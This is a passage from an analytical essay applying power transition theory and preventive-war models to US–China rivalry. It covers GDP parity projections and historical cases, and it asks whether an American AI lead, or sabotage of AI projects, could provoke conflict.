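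Geography is a more useful explanation of why Britain gave way to the United States but not to Germany. Most of what Washington wanted was in the Americas, which mattered less to Britain than the North Sea or the route to India. Britain could concede all of it and remain safe, and it needed its ships elsewhere because of Germany. But a German fleet strong enough to satisfy Berlin could have starved Britain. The question with any rising power is therefore whether the leader can safely give it what it wants.

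Britain permanently lost the option of acting independently in the Western Hemisphere when it made these concessions to the United States, and Canada had no veto over the Alaskan decision. The peaceful transition still did far less harm than the violent one. It also gave Britain an ally in both world wars, though no one in London could have counted on that at the time.

### When China would reach parity

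Two growth rates and a starting ratio are enough to estimate when a challenger will reach parity. If both economies grow steadily, the ratio between them grows at the difference between their growth rates, and the time needed is

t = ln(target ratio / current ratio) / (challenger growth − leader growth).

A challenger with 0.65 of the leader's output, growing at 4.5% a year against the leader's 2%, would reach 0.80 of the leader's output in about eight years. This is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.65, or 0.208, divided by the difference in growth rates, 0.025. If AI adds one percentage point to the leader's growth, the difference falls to 1.5 points and the time rises to about 14 years. If it adds 2.5 points, the two economies grow equally fast and the challenger never reaches 0.80.

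The starting ratio of 0.65 is close to the actual ratio of Chinese to American GDP. Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026* repeats the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 projections, which put American GDP for 2026 at $31.8 trillion and Chinese GDP at $20.6 trillion. In its newer forecasts, from October 2026, the IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and China to grow by 4.5% and then 4.0% (SteelOrbis, *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*, 2026).

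| Assumption | Chinese growth | US growth | Years until China reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4.5% | 2.0% | 8 |
| Illustration, one extra US point | 4.5% | 3.0% | 14 |
| Illustration, 2.5 extra US points | 4.5% | 4.5% | Never |
| IMF rates for 2026 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 9 |
| IMF rates for 2027 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12 |
| IMF rates for 2027, one extra US point | 4.0% | 3.3% | 30 |

The same extra point of growth delays the transition by about six years in the illustration and by about 17 with the IMF's rates for 2027. The closer the two growth rates are, the more a small change in either moves the date. Any forecast of the transition year therefore depends on a guess about a difference of one or two percentage points.

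China's growth rate is also falling, which the formula ignores. Suppose the difference in growth rates starts at 2.2 points, as in 2026, and shrinks by 0.2 points a year. It then disappears after 11 years, when China's output is still only about 73% of America's, so no transition occurs, with or without AI.

Prices and exchange rates also affect the comparison. At market exchange rates, China's output was about three-quarters of America's in 2021. The ratio has since fallen, even though China's economy grew faster in real terms, because American prices rose faster and the yuan weakened. It could keep falling. The IMF expects consumer prices in 2026 to rise by 3.6% in the United States and 1% in China. At a fixed exchange rate, adding those figures to real growth suggests that output in dollars would grow by 5.9% in the United States and 5.5% in China. The table measures China's progress at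 constant prices, which is probably closer to what Organski meant by power.

### Measures that already put China ahead

GDP at market exchange rates reflects what a country can buy abroad. Purchasing-power measures value goods and services at common prices, so a haircut or a soldier's pay counts for more where it is cheap. Brand Spur's *China Leads Global Economy Rankings As Nigeria Emerges Africa’s Biggest Economy* (2026) gives the IMF's purchasing-power GDP figures as $43.5 trillion for China and $31.8 trillion for the United States. Statistics Times' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2026) reports that the gap is widening.

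Measured by purchasing power, China passed the United States about a decade ago. If that is the right measure, the most dangerous years may have begun already. An American lead in AI would then come too late to postpone them and could only put the United States back ahead.

GDP may also exaggerate the power of a large, poor country, because the country uses much of its output to feed its own people. China's economy was larger than Britain's when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War. To correct for this, the political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person. The last two rows below use his method with the IMF's GDP figures and the 2024 population estimates from *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026).

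| Measure | China's power as a share of America's |
|---|---|
| GDP at purchasing power | 137% |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 65% |
| GDP × GDP per person, purchasing power | 45% |
| GDP × GDP per person, market exchange rates | 10% |

Depending on the measure, China overtook the United States long ago, is about a decade from parity, or is still far from it. Counting allies also changes the result. If we follow Kim and add only Germany's GDP of $5.3 trillion to the American side, China's GDP at market exchange rates drops from 65% to 56% of that side's total. None of these figures includes political capacity, which is the hardest of Organski's three factors to measure in a country as different from the others as China.

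No single measure is best for AI. Engineers, electricity and construction are cheaper in China, so purchasing power is the better guide to what China's spending on them can buy. Market exchange rates are better for advanced chips, which China buys at world prices when Washington allows the sale.

### What AI does to the three sources of power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a political science preprint from August 2026, argues that most scholarship treats AI as a separate capability or a single sector. It proposes treating AI as something that affects population, productivity and political capacity, the inputs power transition theory already uses to define power. The paper is conceptual and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, but its proposal is useful because it directs attention to how a better model would change a whole country's growth.

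AI affects the first input, population, by doing work that would otherwise need people. The United Nations projects that China's population will fall from 1,419 million in 2024 to 639 million in 2100, while America's will rise from 345 million to 421 million. Automation might therefore help China more, since it stands to lose so many workers.

In *The Global Transition*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They simulate the world economy to 2100 in 17 regions, and let each country decide every year whether to adopt its newest automation technology. In their baseline, China ends the century with 14.9% of world output and the United States with 14.4%. If AI is transformative, which they define as capital's share of income growing ten times as fast as it has recently, China ends with 16.9% and the United States with 25.3%. China's output would then be about two-thirds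 of America's, roughly the same ratio as today at market exchange rates.

The baseline is very sensitive to population. With the United Nations' 2017 projections, which forecast more Chinese births, China's share in 2100 was 25.6% and America's 11.2%. If the United States ended all immigration, its share under the newer projections would fall from 14.4% to 9.2%. A change in immigration policy could therefore reduce American relative power by about as much as some people hope AI will increase it. The result also depends on the model's assumption that the United States keeps a technological edge over China throughout the century.

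The time to parity depends on the difference between what AI adds to American growth and what it adds to Chinese growth. Each contribution depends on how good the models are and how quickly businesses adopt them. Suppose American models raise productivity by 10% wherever a business uses them, and Chinese models by 8%. If AI spreads to another 5% of each economy every year, it adds 0.5 points to American growth and 0.4 to Chinese growth. Starting from the IMF's growth rates for 2026, this sizeable advantage in quality delays parity by only six months, from about 9.4 years away to 9.9.

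If AI spreads to 10% of the American economy each year and 5% of the Chinese one, it adds 1 percentage point to American growth and 0.4 points to Chinese growth, and parity is 13 years away. If the speeds are reversed, so that China adopts its weaker models twice as fast, AI adds 0.5 points to American growth and 0.8 to Chinese growth. Parity then arrives in a little over eight years, sooner than without AI. America can therefore lead in AI models while AI speeds up the power transition, which is the possibility that Ding's work on diffusion raises.

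Once a technology has spread everywhere, it stops adding to growth until a better one comes along. If AI gave the United States a one-off gain of 10% in output, parity would come about four years later at the IMF's growth rates for 2026. If China made the same gain a few years later, that delay would disappear. Sullivan and Feldman write that some people think rivals will copy breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. An early lead delays parity for long only if the second group is right.

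The AI boom has so far helped American growth less than the spending might suggest, because much of the money pays for equipment made abroad. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that these large imports offset the investment's boost to the American economy. The IMF's forecast of 2.3% for American growth already includes this investment. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) lists a fall in AI share prices among the main risks. If a crash cut American growth by one percentage point and did not affect China's, parity would be only six or seven years away at the growth rates for 2026.

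Political capacity is the least studied of the three. AI could help a government collect taxes, detect fraud and manage a war economy, and the Chinese state may be quicker than the American one to use it in these ways. AI could also weaken a government by putting people out of work faster than the government can help them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) counts downstream political effects among the five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries. It also stresses that a state with AGI would have to apply it to tasks where it is worth the cost, and that this may sometimes fail. If it does, having the best AI would not make a country more powerful in Organski's terms.

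All of this assumes that the sources of national power stay the same. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI may change how nations create power and what they go to war over, as well as strengthen existing forces. If machines do most of the work, chips and electricity might largely replace population as a source of power. The United States would do well on chips and China on electricity, and GDP would be a poor guide to which was ahead.

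AI could also make power transitions faster. The transitions Organski studied took decades, which gave Britain time to make one concession after another. If AI let a state with 65% of its rival's output grow ten percentage points faster per year than that rival, it would reach parity in about four and a half years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could produce pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. Governments might then disagree about whether a transition was happening at all.

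An American lead in AI postpones parity if American businesses use AI at least as widely as Chinese ones, the gains last for years, and China cannot quickly copy them. Chip controls may help with the last condition by slowing Chinese growth. But they also affect Organski's other condition, dissatisfaction, because a state that believes the leader is deliberately holding it back has one more reason to want different rules. At the IMF's growth rates for 2027, parity is 12 years away, and controls that cut Chinese growth by half a percentage point would make it about 17. Whether the delay makes war less likely depends on what China comes to want in those extra five years and on whether the United States uses the time to offer it concessions.

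## Why a state facing decline may attack first

If a declining state is ever going to fight a rising one, it would rather fight now, while its odds are better. A state starts a preventive war to stop a future loss of relative power, whereas a preemptive war answers an attack that a government believes is imminent. In *Preventive War*, Levy sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later" and notes that the particular quarrel matters less than power itself.

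Fear of decline doesn't fully explain why states fight, because war is destructive and there should still be a settlement that both prefer to it, as in the earlier bargaining example. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that the difficulty is keeping to such a bargain. The rising state can promise to be generous, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no court can hold it to its promise. This is called a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

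### Fearon's condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, two states divide a good worth 1 in each period, say a year. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 this year and with a higher probability p2 from next year on. War costs the declining state c, and the winner keeps the whole good for ever. Both states weight next year's payoff by d, the following year's by d², and so on. Since d is less than 1, having the whole good for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today.

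If the declining state attacks at once, it expects

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will demand as much next year as it can without provoking a war. This leaves the declining state with a yearly share of

1 − p2 − c(1 − d),

where the last term is the cost of war spread over all later years. The rising state can try to make up for this in advance, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole good. The best peace available to the declining state is therefore worth

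1 + d[1 − p2 − c(1 − d)]/(1 − d).

It attacks if war is worth more than that. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².

With d = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. If p1 is 0.3 and war costs 2, the declining state expects 7 − 2 = 5 from attacking. It prefers to attack if the rising state's chance of winning is about to go above roughly 36%, a rise of only six percentage points. A rise this small is enough because the loss is permanent, while the rising state can offer compensation for only one year before it becomes stronger.

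| Cost of war to the declining state | What it expects from attacking now | It attacks if the riser's chance of winning will exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 36% |
| 4 | 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 2 | 39% |
| 6 or more | 1 or less | It never attacks |

The last row reflects a limit that the formula leaves out. The rising state cannot demand more than the whole good, so the worst possible peace gives the declining state everything this year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1. If war costs 6 or more, attacking is worth no more than this peace, however far power is about to shift. When the rising state's demands are below the limit, the cost of war matters surprisingly little. A higher cost makes attacking less attractive, but it also makes waiting worse, because the rising state can demand more when war would cost its rival more.

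The damage from nuclear retaliation would far exceed this limit. A government will accept a very bad peace rather than attack if it believes that retaliation would come and destroy its main cities.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the example with a cost of 2, a jump from 30% to 36% in one year leads to war. The same rise spread evenly over three years does not, because the rising state can make a new concession before each yearly step of two points.

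A reliable guarantee would also remove the motive to attack. If the declining state were assured of 44% of the good in every later year, peace would be worth at least as much to it as attacking, no matter how strong its rival became. With a war cost of 5, a guarantee of about 11% would be enough. So the chance of a preventive war depends partly on which options the declining state expects to still have. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for guarantees of this sort that could accompany an American lead in AI.

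### What the declining state is afraid of

In this model, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the supply of oil.

Neither state misjudges the other's strength or intentions, and both would like to avoid the war, so better intelligence and friendlier leaders alone would not solve the problem. Uncertainty about intentions can still make it worse.

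Fearon points out that the rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this could prevent an attack. The old European practice of compensation, in which a state that won territory let its rivals make matching gains, worked this way. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to attack now.

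Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalizes this argument. Avoiding war leaves the two states a surplus, equal to everything there is to divide minus the total they could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than this surplus.

In Powell's version of the preventive war model, fighting permanently destroys a fraction f of the good. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

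shift in the chance of winning × (1 − f) > f.

If war would destroy a tenth of the good, the shift has to exceed 11 percentage points, and if it would destroy a quarter, 33 points. If war would destroy half or more, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. These thresholds are higher than Fearon's mainly because the declining state makes the offers in Powell's version, and so keeps more of what peace saves. How easily decline leads to war therefore depends on which state has more bargaining power, which is hard to observe in real disputes.

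Powell shows that two other routes to war work the same way. The first arises when striking first brings a large advantage, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike and so risks a shift in power. The second arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed.

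Powell adds a cause of war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival means paying for an army every year, and a state may prefer to fight if the long-run total is larger than the expected cost of eliminating the threat.

### When the shift is uncertain or the attack may fail

In Fearon's model everyone knows how much power will shift and when, but real governments have to guess. A declining state can therefore attack because of a shift that might never happen, if the shift is reasonably likely. In the earlier example with a war cost of 2, suppose the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 30% to 50% only if a new weapon works. If the weapon has a one in four chance of working, the declining state expects its rival's chance of winning to be 35% and waits. If the weapon has a one in three chance, the declining state expects nearly 37% and attacks.

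*Peaceful Uncertainty* studies states that have to estimate future power from present and past capabilities and revise their estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states know how power will shift, because a government that doubts its forecast has less reason to choose a certain war now.

Uncertainty can also make an attack more likely, especially if the rising state can hide what it is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, while earlier models treated them as a result of economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the rising state from making it, and there is no war. If the investment is hidden, the rising state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only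 once it is finished. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over suspected weapons programmes, and inspectors then found that Iraq had no active nuclear programme.

The attack may also fail to stop the shift. In the same example, the declining state loses 0.2 a year if its rival jumps to 50%, or 1.8 over all later years. A limited raid with losses of 1 and an even chance of preventing the jump saves only 0.9 on average. If the raid is certain to work but delays the jump by just two years, it saves about 0.34. A government that expects a weapon to stop its rival permanently should therefore be much more willing to attack than one that expects to attack again every few years. Governments often learn only afterwards whether they stopped the rival or just delayed it.

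### How often declining states attack

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies a broader set of 79 major wars between states and estimates that only 29% of them (about 23) were preemptive, preventive or both. The number that were purely preventive is smaller still.

Dale Copeland made the most ambitious historical case in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that a dominant military power usually starts a major war when it expects a deep decline that it cannot prevent. If there are several great powers, it must be much stronger than each of the others to attack, because it may have to fight more than one. If there are only two, a state that is only equal to its rival may take the risk. Copeland tests this against the two world wars, the main crises of the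 Cold War and several earlier conflicts, going back to Sparta and Athens.

In Organski's theory, the dissatisfied challenger starts the war, while in Copeland's the leading military power does. Germany before 1914 could fit either description. It challenged Britain at sea, but on land it was the strongest power in Europe and feared Russia, whose army was due to complete a large expansion by 1917.

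Copeland thinks German leaders wanted a major war in July 1914 because they feared falling behind Russia. Fearon agrees that this fear made them more willing to risk one, but thinks they hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. If so, the preventive motive made war more likely but was not enough to cause it, which Levy says is the usual pattern.

We also cannot use a list made up mostly of wars and crises to estimate how often states decline without attacking anyone. Britain lost first place to the United States and never fought it over that loss. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy expected the motive for preventive war to depend on how fast a state thinks it is declining, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a future war is. Britain expected to fall far behind the United States but thought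 war with it increasingly unlikely.

The theory is hard to test statistically because it is about what leaders expect, while most data record the power that states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a model to forecast each state's future power. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, others are more likely to start a war against it. This is better evidence than hand-picked cases. But the finding depends on leaders at the time having expected roughly what the model forecasts, and a link between growing power and being attacked doesn't show that fear of decline was the reason.

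Experiments can control what players expect. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising side made an offer and the declining side accepted it or fought. The rising side's chance of winning went up between the stages. Smaller increases led to fewer fights, as Fearon's condition implies. The players risked only modest sums, so the result supports the logic of the argument more than any estimate of how governments behave.

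### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Acquiring a nuclear weapon is the clearest case of a large and sudden shift in power, because a state either has one or does not. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

Many of the attacks on nuclear programs took place during wars that had already started for other reasons. The Allies sabotaged and bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 were closer to purely preventive attacks, as were the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025.

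Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also collected cases up to 2000 in which a government seriously considered an attack but didn't carry it out. They found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. In 2020 other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

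Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. This is consistent with the argument about nuclear weapons, because the targets had not yet built any. It suggests that governments will take considerable risks to attack a target while it is still weak enough.

But governments have refrained far more often than they have attacked. None of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons is known to have had its nuclear facilities attacked before it built its first bomb. The United States considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it both times.

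Attacks have also had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger and more secret nuclear program, which had made substantial progress by the Gulf War. Syria doesn't appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for a dominant state acquiring a decisive new technology first, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union started a preventive war.

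The atomic monopoly gave the United States less leverage than some of its leaders had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more cooperative at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945, but his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded almost nothing. Communist governments took control across Eastern Europe over the next three years, and in 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during that crisis, but none could carry atomic bombs.

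The American monopoly on the atomic bomb may have deterred further Soviet aggression. Stalin didn't shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin or invade Western Europe. But he may not have wanted to invade anyway, and his country had just lost about 27 million people. It is easier to show that the monopoly failed to win concessions from him than that it stopped him from taking more.

The Soviet Union had several reasons not to attack. It could not have prevented the American bomb, because the shift in power was complete by the time everyone could see it. It also could not strike American factories and laboratories. Invading Western Europe would have left the bomb in American hands and given Washington a reason to use it.

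Moscow also expected its disadvantage to be temporary. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and spies had already given his scientists details of the American design. In Fearon's model the loss of power is permanent. With the numbers used above, a loss that lasts only four years does about a third as much harm, so it gives a state much less reason to fight.

Once Washington had the bomb, it became the declining side in one important respect, since its monopoly was bound to end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy the capacity of any potentially hostile country to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of them. (Washington proposed such control in the Baruch Plan of 1946.)

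The American government never adopted the idea, partly because it probably couldn't have won quickly. It had nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the country surrender. American planners assumed that the Soviet army could meanwhile overrun much of Western Europe.

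American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the nuclear monopoly before the American government had to decide whether to fight to preserve it.

Moral objections mattered too, although it's hard to say how much. A government strategy review in April 1950 noted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that it would probably not defeat the Soviet Union. That August the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech, and President Truman then said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war. Since there were both moral and military reasons not to attack, the case doesn't show what Washington would have done with enough bombs to win easily.

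### The peaceful Soviet decline

The Soviet Union had a stronger motive for preventive war in the 1980s, because it had a huge army and a failing economy. By Maddison's estimates, its output fell from about 43% of America's in 1973 to 34% in 1990. Its chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned in the early 1980s that American electronics were transforming conventional weapons. Yet Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan, cut the army by half a million men, let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe and accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

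Defenders of the theory can say that the decline was slow at first. Nine percentage points in 17 years is about half a point a year, and in the model, states can bargain their way through a shift of that speed. Copeland's theory also requires leaders to see decline as inevitable, and Gorbachev believed until quite late that reform would revive the economy. These replies are convincing for the years up to 1988, but much less so for 1989 to 1991, when the Soviet Union lost its allies and then its own republics in under three years.

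Nuclear weapons explain more. A war with NATO could have destroyed the Soviet Union, which would have been worse than any loss of influence. This is what the last row of the table implies. But the Soviet Union faced this nuclear threat throughout its decline, so we cannot tell from its case whether a state in rapid decline would have stayed peaceful without such weapons.

Nuclear weapons also gave Moscow reason to expect that nobody would invade, however weak its economy became. That kind of guarantee removes the motive to attack. In partial compensation, West Germany promised 12 billion marks in 1990, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, towards the cost of bringing Soviet troops home and housing them.

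Moscow's view of American intentions may have mattered as much. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that contains its rival through limited measures short of war. This gives a hostile rival less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so the declining state can put more trust in cooperation. The declining state fights only if it knows that the rival's goals conflict with its own. Soviet leaders had been much more fearful a few years earlier. In November 1983 they put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert during a NATO exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet decline might have been more dangerous if the country's leaders had still been that fearful.

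The sudden loss of power did lead to an attempt to use force inside the Soviet Union. In August 1991, senior officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev the day before several republics were due to sign a treaty transferring much of Moscow's power to them. Powell's general condition covers coups as well as wars, and the timing fits it well, since the plotters expected to be much weaker if they waited. The coup collapsed within three days and sped up the decline it was meant to prevent, and the Soviet Union broke up by the end of the year.

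## Whether an American AI lead could provoke an attack

Most writing on the rivalry between the United States and China treats America as the declining state and China as the rising one, and so assumes that America would have the motive for preventive war. AI could reverse these positions by making American power grow faster than China's, so that the dominant state would also be the rising one. After four decades of catching up, China might suddenly expect to be much weaker in future than it is now, and its leaders would then have more reason than America's to fight early.

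An attack would still be a strange choice for the weaker side. Copeland expects preventive attacks to come from states at least as strong as their rivals, and China would be attacking a country with more computing power, more nuclear warheads and more allies. For an attack to make sense, China's leaders would have to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, that it would use this advantage to threaten China's survival, that an attack or sabotage would stop it, and that China could withstand the consequences. If they firmly rejected any one of these beliefs, they would lose most of their reason to attack.

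### Whether Beijing would expect a decisive American advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country overpower its rivals in most conflicts, though they would keep their nuclear deterrents. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation and decide its rivals' fate, and only this kind of advantage clearly threatens China's survival.

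Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for an advantage this large. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They assume both conditions, without arguing that either will be met, because advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume them. They then work out what else would follow.

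James Fearon, who devised the model of preventive war described earlier, doubts the second condition. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AI is unlikely to let one country safely disarm another that has looked after its nuclear forces. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole operation would succeed about 37% of the time. Even at 99.99% per step, it would fail about one time in ten, and a single failure could lead to the destruction of one of the attacker's cities. The defender could also add decoys, or choose its movements at random so that no computer could predict them.

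Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but American superiority has given Washington no noticeable power to stop it from building nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, an AI boom could make the United States far richer without making China any easier to invade.

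Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since by hypothesis we can't conceive of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Fearon's case is strongest where the limits come from physics or missing information, and weaker where it relies on the defender adapting in time. He accepts that AI could weaken a country's existing nuclear forces and that repairing the damage might involve a dangerous arms race. If AI exposed those forces within a year and the remedy took five, they would be vulnerable for the four years in between.

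The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that Chinese leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right, since leaders could act on fear of an impossible breakthrough or ignore a real one. Several signs suggest that Beijing doesn't currently expect such a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, and find little public evidence that China is racing to build it. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

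This scepticism makes war less likely, but American leaders could persuade Beijing to abandon it. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to an American lead. Mueller advises the leading country to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to oversell it. The newsletter Import AI describes a related problem for government advisers. Officials who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but they may also be more tempted to attack a rival that is building it.

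Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period before AGI in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster, more open race might be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. But a faster race could shift power more quickly, and in Fearon's model that leaves the rising state less time to make the concessions that prevent war.

### Whether Washington would use the advantage against China

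Beijing could expect an American advantage without fearing for its survival. Britain, for example, did not expect the United States to conquer it. American advocates of an AI lead have made such trust harder. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that democracies' military superiority might bring about an "eternal 1991". For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year its Soviet counterpart lost power and the Soviet Union then dissolved. Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as one reason China and Russia would have to worry about their security. Rendall and colleagues read Aschenbrenner's plan as requiring the United States either to intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or to disarm China and overthrow its government.

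The United States might gain the power to do this and decide against it. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a country achieve its aims from one that lets it do so with almost no loss or risk to itself. With the first kind, a confrontation with China could still disrupt trade, divert resources from a booming economy and put some American cities at risk, so the United States would have good reasons to leave China alone. But China would be relying on every later American government to make the same choice, and it is unclear whether a dominant state can bind its future governments.

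China could also want to stop the American project even if it fully trusted American intentions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that a state that lost control of a very powerful AI would endanger every other state too. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of American dominance and loss of control go together, because the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A promise not to attack China would not reduce its fear that the United States might lose control. Evidence that American laboratories could control their models would help, but evidence of perfect control might make China more afraid of an American attack.

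### Whether sabotage would stop it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, and if one makes a bid for a strategic monopoly, the others disable its project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state makes the bid. They claim that the AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

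If it worked, the arrangement would give China the kind of guarantee that removes the motive for preventive war in Fearon's model. Unlike nuclear deterrence, though, it would require a country to carry out its threat of sabotage before its rival had done anything hostile. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation hopes never to carry it out, and would do so only after an unmistakable nuclear attack.

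*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious time to attack, because an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually and a government can always wait another month.

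Delaney agrees that the United States could expand its projects in steps too small to provoke a response, but he doesn't think this defeats the argument. Vague threats can deter. Russian pilots near NATO airspace, for example, don't know exactly what would get them shot down. A government could also use minor sabotage to show where its limits were before doing anything worse. This would work only if the victim noticed the sabotage, worked out who was responsible and understood it as a warning. If the victim took it for the start of a larger attack, the sabotage could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

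Sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it, so a longer American lead makes a single act of sabotage less useful to China, even though it gives China more to fear. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months. American models are six to seven months ahead, so a six-month delay would remove almost the whole lead. If the lead were 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes, the same delay would leave the United States at least six months ahead, and China would have to act again.

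According to Katzke and Futerman, if Chinese spies can copy American models, China has little need to attack, but the United States gains no lasting advantage. If American security keeps the spies out, China has more reason to attack and knows less about how close the project is to success. Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let Americans reach AGI first, then follow quickly and put it to better use, in which case it would want American laboratories to keep working.

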